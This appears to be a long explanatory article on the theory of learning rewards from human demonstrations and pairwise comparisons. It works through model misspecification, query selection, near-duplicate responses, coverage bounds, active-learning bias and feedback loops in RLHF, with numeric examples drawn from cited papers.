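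The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model of human behavior, one can construct a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the model and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones. Yet for this person, the squared error in the inferred reward parameters θ is more than half the maximum possible within the allowed values of θ.

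The construction gives the person a quirk that affects exactly the choice the learner observes. In the researchers' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when θ is near 1. Suppose that the learner sees one choice, 0.95, and concludes that θ is high. In fact, the person's θ is below 0.001, but they have a billionfold preference for a tiny interval around 0.95. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, so the learner's model of the person is nearly right on average but completely wrong about the one choice in the data. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, because the interval is so small that a person with such a quirk would rarely produce that demonstration.

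The optimistic theorem needs two assumptions. First, the true θ must be the only one that best fits the demonstrations when the learner has the right model of the person. This sets partial identifiability aside. Second, the probability of each action must be strongly log-concave in θ, for both the real person and the assumed model. This means that, as a function of θ, the logarithm of the probability curves downwards everywhere, by at least some constant c. In particular, once a rise in θ has made an action less likely, a further rise cannot make it more likely again. If somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not switch them to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

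expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the situations that the person actually encounters. If an improved model halves the divergence, it halves the bound on the squared error.

The bound is linear but can be very loose. For a person who has a false idea of how the world responds to their actions, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

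2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

times the size of the false belief. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 80,000, so even a small false belief leaves the guarantee nearly empty. They also found a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails. And a small error in θ does not ensure good behaviour, since some environments would magnify it.

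The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In three small grid worlds, the unknown θ was the value of reaching a goal, and a simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping off course or cared too much about the near future. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the person. The same was true in versions of Lunar Lander where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from a pilot who misjudged the engines or was still learning to fly.

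For the test with human data, 10 people flew the lander. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true model of human behaviour. They then shifted the learner's assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation, and the learner inferred the landing pad's position more accurately as the assumed model improved. This is good evidence that the adversarial case is not typical. But the assumed model always moved straight towards the correct one, and the learner only had to infer a single number, whereas a chatbot's reward model has to learn far more.

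Large errors in the model are different. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They tested these simulated people in 20 random environments with 10 states each, where the learner had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates. When the learner knew exactly how the person was irrational, some degree of seven of the eight kinds led to better inferences than perfect rationality did.

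In one driving task, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. The driver who planned furthest ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner's average loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 that comes from guessing. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to it, and otherwise merged. This showed whether the driver placed a high value on speed, and cut the loss to 0.690.

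Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume, as most methods do, that people are rational apart from random noise. The resulting harm was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality, and the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a small prize nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider the larger one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small prize is worth nearly as much as the large one.

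Part of the damage comes from the scoring rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and all the people were simulated. The result still fits with the work of Hong and colleagues, whose reassurance concerns small errors, because treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy is a large error. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree did much better than one that used the noisy model.

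### Mistaking what the person chose from

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

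The researchers classify such errors by how the options in the robot's model overlap with the real ones, and by whether the best option was available to the person. They generated 24 cases of each class in grid worlds containing lava, with simulated people giving demonstrations. Regret here is the reward lost because the robot assumed the wrong options, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

| Class | Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best one? | Average regret |
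|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real ones, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones, plus others | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the real ones, plus others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most of these errors did not matter much. When the best option was available to the person, the errors did no appreciable harm on average. The regrets in classes A1 and A2 cancel exactly, because swapping the robot's options with the person's turns a case in one class into a case in the other with the opposite regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero whenever a case and its swapped version are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set.

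In class B3 the inference can reverse. Suppose that a person dislikes lava but can think of only two routes, one crossing six squares of it and the other five. They choose five. The robot assumes that the alternative was a route with one square. If w is the reward per square of lava, the robot calculates the probability of the person's choice as

σ(5w − w) = σ(4w),

which is highest when w is large and positive. It concludes that the person likes lava. This can happen only when the chosen option is the worst of those in the robot's model, and the highest regret in the class was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, which makes class A2 more likely and B3 less.

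Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this problem because the program selects the two options shown to the rater, so they are known. This is an advantage over demonstrations, though a rater who skims one of two long answers has not quite chosen between the full answers.

### Fixed questions and ideal raters

The theorems about comparisons assume a single rater who has one unchanging reward, will answer any number of questions, and makes errors that follow a known formula. Real data often come from many people. InstructGPT, for instance, learned a single reward from the answers of contractors who may have wanted different things, and none of these results shows whose preferences such a reward represents.

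The theorems also take the questions as given. Skalse and colleagues assume that raters have compared every possible pair many times, so how often each pair comes up makes no difference. It can matter in real datasets, which contain only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. None of these results covers the case where the learned reward influences the next question, as it did with Hopper.

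## How the choice of queries changes the learned reward

Two teams could question the same raters and fit the same kind of reward model, yet learn different rewards, however many answers they collect, because they asked about the pairs in different proportions. This can happen only if the raters depart from the Bradley–Terry model. If they follow it, the mix of queries affects how precise the learned reward is but not which reward the fit converges to as answers accumulate.

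### Where the query counts enter

Take one option x, and let n(x, y) be the number of queries that compare it with y. Write p for the share of those answers that favour x, and σ for the share that the model predicts, σ(r(x) − r(y)). During fitting, an answer for x pushes r(x) up by 1 − σ, the probability that the model had given to the opposite answer, and an answer for y pushes it down by σ. Together, the answers about this pair push r(x) by

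n(x, y) × [p(1 − σ) − (1 − p)σ] = n(x, y) × [p − σ].

Fitting ends when the pushes on every option cancel out:

Σ_y n(x, y) [p(x preferred to y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))] = 0, for every option x.

This version has no penalty on large rewards and lets the reward model assign any number to each option. A neural network is more constrained, because changing the reward of one response also changes the rewards of similar ones.

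Each bracket is a prediction error, the observed share minus the predicted one. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and give plenty of answers, every error is zero at the true rewards, so changing the counts doesn't change the learned rewards. But if no set of rewards reproduces all the observed shares, some errors must remain, and the fit balances them against one another, weighting each by its count.

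### Three answers and four kinds of rater

Suppose raters compare three chatbot answers, A, B and C. From best to worst, 35% of the raters rank them A, B, C; 15% rank them B, A, C; 25% rank them B, C, A; and 25% rank them C, A, B. No rater makes a mistake or contradicts themselves. Across all raters, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A and C tie.

No reward function fits these shares. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% share means A is 0.41 points ahead of B, and a 75% share means B is 1.10 ahead of C. A should therefore be about 1.5 ahead of C, but their tie requires a gap of zero. The table shows the fitted rewards with unlimited answers, with C's reward set to 0 because the zero point is arbitrary.

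| Queries | Reward of A | Reward of B | Predicted: A beats B (true share 60%) | Predicted: B beats C (75%) | Predicted: A beats C (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0.48 | 0.55 | 48% | 63% | 62% |
| A–B twice as often as the others | 0.57 | 0.45 | 53% | 61% | 64% |
| A–B never | 0.00 | 1.10 | 25% | 75% | 50% |

When all three pairs are queried equally often, the contradiction makes the fit miss each share by about 12 percentage points. B ranks first, even though most raters prefer A to B and the data include that comparison. When A–B queries are twice as common, the error on that pair falls to 7 points, the other two errors rise to 14, and A ranks first.

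The order switches when A–B queries are 1.25 times as common as each of the others. At the switch A and B have the same reward, so the model predicts a 50% share between them and the same share s for each of them against C. If A–B queries are k times as common as the others, the equations for A and B are

k(0.60 − 0.50) + (0.50 − s) = 0 and k(0.40 − 0.50) + (0.75 − s) = 0.

Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.2k = 0.25, so k = 1.25.

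The last row of the table is perhaps the most worrying, because a developer would see no sign of trouble. Without any A–B queries, the reward model needs only two numbers to fit the two shares in its data, and it fits them perfectly. Yet it predicts that B would beat A 75% of the time, when B would actually lose more than half the time.

It isn't obvious which answer should win. More raters put B first than A (40% against 35%), but A beats B head to head and loses to no other answer. Voting theorists have long argued over such cases. The problem with the fit is that its winner depends on how often each pair was compared. Those frequencies may be accidental, or an adaptive querying rule may have set them in response to raters' earlier choices.

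### The closest wrong model

What happens in the example is an instance of a general result. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the true share of answers that favour each response over each other one, without assuming that the shares follow any formula. They prove that the usual loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

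the average, over queries, of KL(true share, predicted share),

where KL is the divergence that Hong and colleagues used to measure errors in a model of a person. Each pair counts in proportion to how often the data compare it. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the raters, but the query distribution defines what "closest" means.

The researchers checked the convergence in a simulation. They distorted preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model so that no reward could reproduce them, but kept the closest reward the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward came close to that target both with and without the distortion. The predicted shares were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the distorted preferences, compared with 2.8 for the originals. More data brought the fit nearer to the closest model but could not remove the gap between that model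 and the raters' preferences. The simulation did not vary how often each pair came up, so the evidence that this frequency affects the learned reward comes from the theorem.

Pukdee and colleagues also offer a way to spot data that the Bradley–Terry model is likely to get wrong. They prove that the model can represent the preferences exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are statistically independent. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. Independence fails badly if, for example, someone produces each winning response by editing the losing one. The researchers acknowledge that independence is difficult to test in real text, but a developer usually knows how the pairs were made.

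### Fitting a reward as holding an election

An option's average win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the options it could be compared with. When every pair is equally common, the fitting equation makes each option's average win rate in the data equal to the one that the fitted rewards predict. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the fitted rewards rank the options by their actual average win rates.

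Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for the usual fit with a small penalty on large rewards. They assume unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any option any reward. The resulting order is that of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point whenever a voter ranks them above a rival. In the example with three answers, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win, the average win rates are

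A: (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.533,
B: (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.550,
C: (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.417.

The researchers apply the result to what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include who the rater is and, in data that mixes labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, which of the two the rater was judging.

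Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If 80% of users prefer other content, the fitted reward for that content is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points higher. The gap is the same whether the grant is a minor convenience for the remaining 20% or determines whether they can afford college. A regression on numerical ratings would at least recover the average benefit.

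Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters, like tactical voters, can have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-answer example, the raters who rank C first prefer A to B, but B wins. If more than a fifth of them claimed to prefer A to C, A's average win rate would exceed B's. Contractors paid per comparison have little reason to do this, but users with a stake in the result might.

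Choosing better queries cannot solve all of this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) describes two populations of raters whose pooled answers about a pair of options are identical. In the first, every rater's reward for option b is 0.69 higher than for option a, so a wins a third of the time. In a version of the second, half of the raters have a gap of 6.9 in favour of b, and the rest have a gap of about 0.69 in favour of a. Option a again wins a third of the time, but the average gap is now 3.1 in favour of b. No method that uses only the pooled answers about these two options can recover the average reward in both populations. This is a case of partial identifiability, so repeating the query doesn't help.

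### Near-duplicates

The Borda count has a weakness that matters for chatbots, because adding a copy of one candidate can change who wins. Suppose that the dataset in the three-answer example also contains an exact copy of B, and that every pair is still equally common. The copy and the original each beat the other half of the time. The average win rates become

A: (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.550,
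B: (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.5375,

and A now comes first. The copy gives A another opponent that it usually beats, while B gains only an opponent that it ties with. No rater has changed their mind, and the new answers contain no information that the old ones lacked.

Exact copies are easy to find and merge, but language models produce many responses that differ only by a synonym or a turn of phrase, so Procaccia and colleagues define a standard for approximate clones. A fitting method meets it if adding an option close enough to an existing one changes the learned rewards arbitrarily little and gives the two near-duplicates nearly the same reward. The standard applies only when the data match the population's true preference shares for every pair, because extra answers can legitimately change a reward when the data are noisy.

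Duplicating an option can change which option the usual fit ranks first. The proof uses three options and three kinds of rater who make Bradley–Terry errors. The first, second and third options initially have average win rates of 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47. Duplicating the third option moves the second to the top, because the second beats the third 64% of the time, while the first beats it only 45% of the time.

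Their remedy is to give each option a weight. Every possible response is a point in a space where similar responses are close together. An option's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other option in the dataset, and the loss for a pair is multiplied by both options' weights. For example, if the space is a square, options at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth option right beside the last one changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two neighbours share the remaining 0.42, so most of the new option's weight comes from the option it resembles.

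Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit meets their standard if similar responses have similar rewards for every rater. In the three-answer example, the average win rates return to 0.533 and 0.550 if B and its exact copy share one option's weight. When the options are evenly spread through the space, the weighted fit is the same as the usual one.

With the weighting, the result still depends on a query distribution, but one that somebody has chosen rather than an accidental one. The researchers show that the weighted loss approximates the loss for a dataset containing every possible response. But somebody has to decide which responses count as possible and how to measure the distance between them. Adding "not" to a sentence may barely move it in the space used to measure distance, yet reverse what raters think of it.

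To bring the theory closer to practice, the researchers ran a case study with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, then simulated three kinds of rater. The first kind, 40% of the population, really liked romance, was mildly interested in art and very uninterested in food. The second, 30%, preferred food, then romance, then art. The third, also 30%, preferred art, then food, then romance.

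One dataset of 1,000 comparisons covered romance, art and food. Another of the same size added a fourth topic, restaurants, which is nearly the same as food. With the usual fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed between the two datasets.

The switch is expected from the win rates. If the simulated raters followed their assigned tastes exactly, they would prefer art to food 70% of the time and romance to food only 40%. Extra descriptions of food would then raise art's average win rate from 0.50 to 0.55 and lower romance's from 0.53 to 0.50.

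The case study shows that near-duplicates can change the outcome with ordinary text and a neural network, where each response appears in only one comparison. It does not show how often this happens. Procaccia and colleagues chose the topics and the tastes, and used a language model in place of human raters. They draw no conclusion about how common clones are in practice, and note that responses to the bare prompt might not divide so sharply into topics. The effect also depends on the raters. If they all shared one ranking and made only Bradley–Terry errors, duplicates would not distort the learned reward with enough comparisons.

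### Thin coverage

Even when the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, a bad mix of queries can leave part of the reward almost unknown. Suppose that the reward of a response is θ₁ × clarity + θ₂ × humour, and that the two responses in each query differ by one unit of just one of these features. If the responses are nearly tied, each answer is close to a coin toss and carries information σ(1 − σ) = 1/4 about the weight in question. The standard error after n answers is then about

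1 / √(n/4) = 2/√n.

The standard error of θ₁ is about 0.1 with 400 comparisons along clarity, and the standard error of θ₂ is about 1.0 with 4 comparisons along humour. The second figure is rough because all four answers agree one time in eight, and then no finite estimate fits them best. Another thousand comparisons along clarity would not make the estimate of θ₂ any more precise.

Theorists have bounded such errors for more general rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set their own result beside a well-known one by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan from 2023. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, learned from n comparisons, the earlier bound holds with probability 1 − δ and has the form

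error ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Here C is a constant, B limits the size of the weights, λ is a small stabilising term, and γ is smaller when answers can be very one-sided. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

The formula weights the squared error in each feature by how much the compared responses differ in that feature. In the example, 400 of the 404 queries concern clarity, so an error of 0.1 in θ₁ contributes 0.99 × 0.1², or about 0.01, to the squared total. An error of 1.0 in θ₂ contributes 0.0099 × 1.0², which is also about 0.01, so the two errors count about equally in the bound. But if a policy starts telling jokes, the error in θ₂ distorts its learned reward ten times as much as the error in θ₁ would for an equal change in clarity.

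For rewards that are not simple weighted sums, the earlier bound also contains terms that do not shrink with more data. Chen and colleagues removed these terms, so their bound goes to zero as the data grows. They assume that the model can represent the true reward, that the reward's parameters lie in a small enough region, and that the comparisons carry some information about every combination of parameters.

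The last condition is demanding because each comparison can inform only one combination. A model with more parameters than comparisons can never satisfy it, so the results can't be applied directly to the reward models behind chatbots, which can have billions of parameters. They are better read as a description of good data than as a guarantee about existing systems.

### Why caution can help

Thin coverage becomes dangerous when training searches for the response with the highest estimated reward. Suppose 100 unusual responses all have a true reward of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 on average. The search would choose the response with that estimate over a well-tested one with a true reward of 1, because it favors responses with large positive errors.

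A cautious method, which theorists call pessimistic, subtracts a margin for uncertainty before choosing. Let w(x) be large enough that the true reward of every option x lies within w(x) of its estimate. The cautious method picks the option with the highest estimate minus w(x). Then

true reward of the choice ≥ its estimate − its w ≥ the best option's estimate − w(best) ≥ true reward of the best option − 2w(best).

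Choosing the option whose estimate has the highest lower end loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best option. With a margin of two standard errors, this rule picks an estimate of 0.5 ± 0.2 over one of 1.0 ± 2.0, because the lower ends are 0.3 and −1.0. Choosing the highest plain estimate can lose as much as the uncertainty about the best option plus the uncertainty about the option picked, which may be very large.

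The cautious method therefore needs data that cover the best behaviour well (partial coverage), whereas the plain one needs data that cover everything it might choose (global coverage). According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), Song and colleagues found a similar difference between training methods. Methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed dataset, need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, while reinforcement learning on the policy's own new responses needs only partial coverage. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is also a crude form of caution.

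Caution steers the system away from good responses that nobody tested. It also protects only against uncertainty that the method can measure. In the three-answer example, unlimited data would shrink every margin to zero, but the winner would still depend on how often raters compared A with B.

Pukdee and colleagues tested whether coverage matters in real preference data. Their measure, connectivity, is low when two candidate rewards agree on the training pairs but disagree on the test responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on one of the four, UltraFeedback, after another reward model had relabelled the test responses.

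| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average gap in learned reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety more than the test's general instructions do, and both did worse than SHP, which had the highest connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, as expected, since the test used its own kind of prompt. It also had the largest gaps between rewards, which make pairs easier to order. The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets that differ in many ways can't establish it. HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but was slightly less accurate. In the researchers' simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

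### A reward that predicts well and guides badly

Accuracy is an average over the pairs in the test, so a reward model can score well and still be wrong about the few responses that training will favour. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) illustrates this in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* with three possible responses to a prompt. True acceptance is the probability that a response is acceptable. The learned reward is 60% true acceptance and 40% an irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour.

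| Response | How often the starting model gives it | True acceptance | Irrelevant feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If the test pairs come from the starting model, more than 92% of the pairs with two different responses contain the first and second responses, and the reward ranks those correctly. The correlation between reward and true acceptance is about 0.88. But the reward is highest for the worst response, which appears too rarely to lower either figure much.

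The starting model's average acceptance is 0.743. RLHF multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.05, the policy mostly gives the first response and average acceptance rises to about 0.86, so moderate training on the faulty reward helps. As β shrinks further, the third response's small lead in learned reward makes the policy give it more often. Acceptance drops below its starting level once β is under about 0.008, and it approaches 0.4 as β goes to zero.

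Gans made up the reward rather than fitting it to anyone's answers, so the example shows how such a failure would work but not how often fitting produces one. Either fault described above could cause the error. Raters might not follow the Bradley–Terry model, or a response that makes up 2% of the data might get too few comparisons for an accurate estimate. Asking about the third response more often than the starting model produces it would fix the second problem. A developer who draws queries at random from the starting model would rarely do this, and the accuracy figures would not show that it was necessary.

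## What theory says about systems that choose their own queries

With a fixed dataset, a developer can at least count how often each pair appears. Once the system helps decide what raters see, those counts depend on earlier answers. This can happen through three loops. In the selection loop, the reward model determines which pairs raters compare. In the supply loop, the policy produces the options, so training it changes which options are available to compare. In the influence loop, the system's behaviour changes how raters answer.

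Selection is a sampling problem because the data misrepresent the raters' preferences without changing them. Supply is also a sampling problem, but it becomes an incentive problem if training rewards the policy for its effect on the next reward model. Influence is an incentive problem whenever a system can get more reward by changing the raters' answers than by acting on them.

### Asking about the closest pair

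A common rule for choosing queries is to ask raters about the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50:50. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, their choice between such a pair is the most informative about the gap between the two rewards. But that assumption fails for the three chatbot answers A, B and C discussed earlier, because no reward function fits the raters' choices among them.

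Suppose the program starts with 100 answers about each pair and refits the reward model after every new answer. To exclude the effects of chance, assume the new answers match the population's shares exactly.

| Answers about A–B, B–C, A–C | Predicted: A beats B (true share 60%) | Predicted: B beats C (75%) | Predicted: A beats C (50%) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 48% | 63% | 62% | B |
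| 125, 100, 100 | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% | A and B tie |
| About 1,100, 100, 100 | 58% | 58% | 67% | A |
| Unlimited, 128, 100 | 60% | 60% | 69% | A |

The A–B prediction starts closest to 50%, so the rule selects A–B queries. After 25 more answers, A ties with B, then moves ahead. The rule keeps selecting A–B for nearly a thousand more answers, until the B–C prediction has fallen to the same level. From then on it occasionally selects B–C, but 28 of those queries are enough to keep the two predictions level, however long the process runs.

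The rule never selects A–C again. In the reward model, A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so once both are positive, A–C always has the most one-sided prediction. The reward model ends up predicting a 69% win for A on the one pair where raters are evenly split. If the raters had followed the Bradley–Terry model, skipping A–C would have caused much less error, because A's true lead over C would have been the sum of the other two true leads.

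The three errors total about 34 percentage points at the end, compared with 35 at the start, but they are now concentrated in the pairs that the rule rarely selects. A developer who tested the reward model on newly collected answers would hardly notice these errors, since nearly all of those answers concern A–B, where the prediction is now right.

### Correcting for the choice

Statisticians call choosing queries from a pool active learning, and they call the answers labels. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) point out that the average loss on the chosen examples is a biased estimate of the average loss over the pool, so training minimises the wrong quantity. If the system obtains labels for a fixed fraction of the pool, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

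David MacKay noted this bias in 1992 but dismissed it on Bayesian grounds. Farquhar and colleagues reply that his argument assumes the model can represent the truth. They also looked at 15 much-cited papers on active learning for images with neural networks and found that only two mentioned the bias and neither corrected it.

Their correction gives each answer a weight. Suppose the program makes M queries from a pool of N items, and let q be the probability with which the rule picked the m-th item at the time. The weight of that item's loss is

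1 + ((N − M) / (N − m)) × (1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If the program picks at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If the pool is much larger than the number of queries, the weight is close to 1/(Nq), so an item picked at ten times the random rate counts for a tenth as much.

The correction works only if every item still in the pool has some chance of selection. The nearest-to-50:50 rule never selects A–C, so there are no A–C answers to weight. The remedy is to add some randomness, for example by picking a pair at random 10% of the time and otherwise following the rule. While the rule favours A–B, that pair then comes up 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3%. In a large pool, an A–B answer gets a weight of about 0.36 and any other answer a weight of 10. With enough answers, the weighted fit returns to the one that equal counts would give, which ranks B first.

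This reduces precision. Out of 3,000 answers, only about 200 would concern the two neglected pairs, yet they would make up two thirds of the weighted total. Weighting can reduce random error when the rule favours examples with a high loss, but not for every rule. It restores the mix in the pool, but doesn't establish that equal counts were right. It also cannot recover judgements about clips that Hopper never produced.

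Removing the bias also didn't always produce a better model. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, the weights brought the fitted line close to the best possible one. When they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, the weights corrected the estimate of the loss, but the network did slightly worse.

The proposed explanation is that two errors had been cancelling each other out. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, because a flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones. Active selection makes the loss too high, because the chosen examples are harder than average. The weights remove only the second error, so it is unclear whether they would help train a reward model, which is usually a large neural network. A larger network would not fix the three-answer example. The case for using the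 weights to test a finished model is stronger, because there is then no overfitting for the selection bias to offset.

### A guarantee with few queries

Some theory is much more favourable to systems that choose their own queries. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) proves that a limited number of human answers can be enough to find a nearly optimal policy. The rater judges single actions as good or bad instead of comparing two options. One example is a robot's backflip, which gets a 1 if it succeeds and a 0 if it doesn't. The answers may contain errors, but the true reward is 1 exactly when the rater would call the action good more than half the time.

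The system first explores its environment without any reward and records the situations and actions it encounters. It then builds a list of queries from these records. At each step, it considers pairs of candidate models of the rater whose predictions nearly match on everything already on the list, and adds the action on which the predictions of two such models could differ most. When the list is complete, the rater answers the queries, and the system fits a model of the rater and works out a policy from its records.

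Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of queries grows no faster than

H × dim²,

where H is the number of steps in the task and dim measures the complexity of the candidate models. Part of this measure is the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of queries in which each answer could still be a surprise after all the previous ones. If the candidates are linear or logistic functions of d features, dim is proportional to d, so doubling the number of features quadruples the bound.

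The bound doesn't depend on how close to optimal the policy has to be or on how complicated the environment is, because the true reward can only be 0 or 1. Once the estimated chance of a "good" answer is on the correct side of 50%, rounding it gives exactly the true reward.

This needs two assumptions. One of the candidate models must describe the rater correctly, and for every action the rater's chance of answering "good" must differ from 50% by more than some fixed margin Δ. A rater who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of about 0.3. Finding out which way a rater leans on a single action takes on the order of 1/Δ² answers, which is about 11 for a margin of 0.3 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.01. Kong and Yang treat Δ as a constant and acknowledge that the problem can become arbitrarily hard as it shrinks. If none of the candidates is right, the best fit can depend on which queries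 are on the list, as it did in the example with the three answers. In that example no reward function fits and A and C tie, which violates the equivalent of both assumptions.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the order of events. The system explores before there is any reward, so the policy cannot skew the pool towards what it is learning to do. The program completes its list before the rater answers anything, so the answers cannot affect the selection. Kong and Yang show that choosing queries well can save a great deal of human effort, but their method does so by removing the selection and supply loops, both of which Christiano and colleagues left in place when they trained Hopper.

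### When a model changes its own data

The supply loop is one case of a model changing its own future data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They also describe a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simple version, a forecast of 50% + θ for heads makes the true chance

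50% + 20% + 0.2θ.

If the forecaster starts at 50%, the coin comes up heads 70% of the time. A new forecast of 70% raises the chance to 74%, and a forecast of 74% raises it to 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast equals the chance of heads. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that refitting it to the data it causes gives the same model.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. When we account for the forecast's effect on the coin, a forecast of 83% has the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then comes up heads only 77% of the time. The deliberate error makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which cuts the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Ordinary refitting never finds this forecast because each refit treats the data as fixed.

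Each refit of the coin forecast reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was. In general, refitting converges if

ε < c / L,

where ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, L limits how strongly the slope of the loss responds to changes in the data or the model, and c is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If the data respond too strongly, each refit can overshoot by more than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions fails.

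*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies this theory to RLHF in an appendix and concludes that convergence is not guaranteed, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the best policy. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, and refitting the reward model moves the second from 0.01 points behind the first to 0.01 ahead. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy switches from always giving the first response to always giving the second. A penalty of strength β also damps the loop, because it makes the second response's share σ(gap/β), where the gap is the second response's reward minus the first's. For β = 1, the share barely moves from 50%. For β = 0.01, it jumps from 27% to 73%, and for β = 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used in their experiments, it goes from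 almost 0 to almost 100%.

A large change in the policy matters less if the refit doesn't depend on the mix of responses. This is the case when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model can represent their reward, and there are many answers that cover the responses well. The policy may then change a lot after one refit, but the next refit won't cause it to change again. It can keep changing only if the model is misspecified or coverage is thin.

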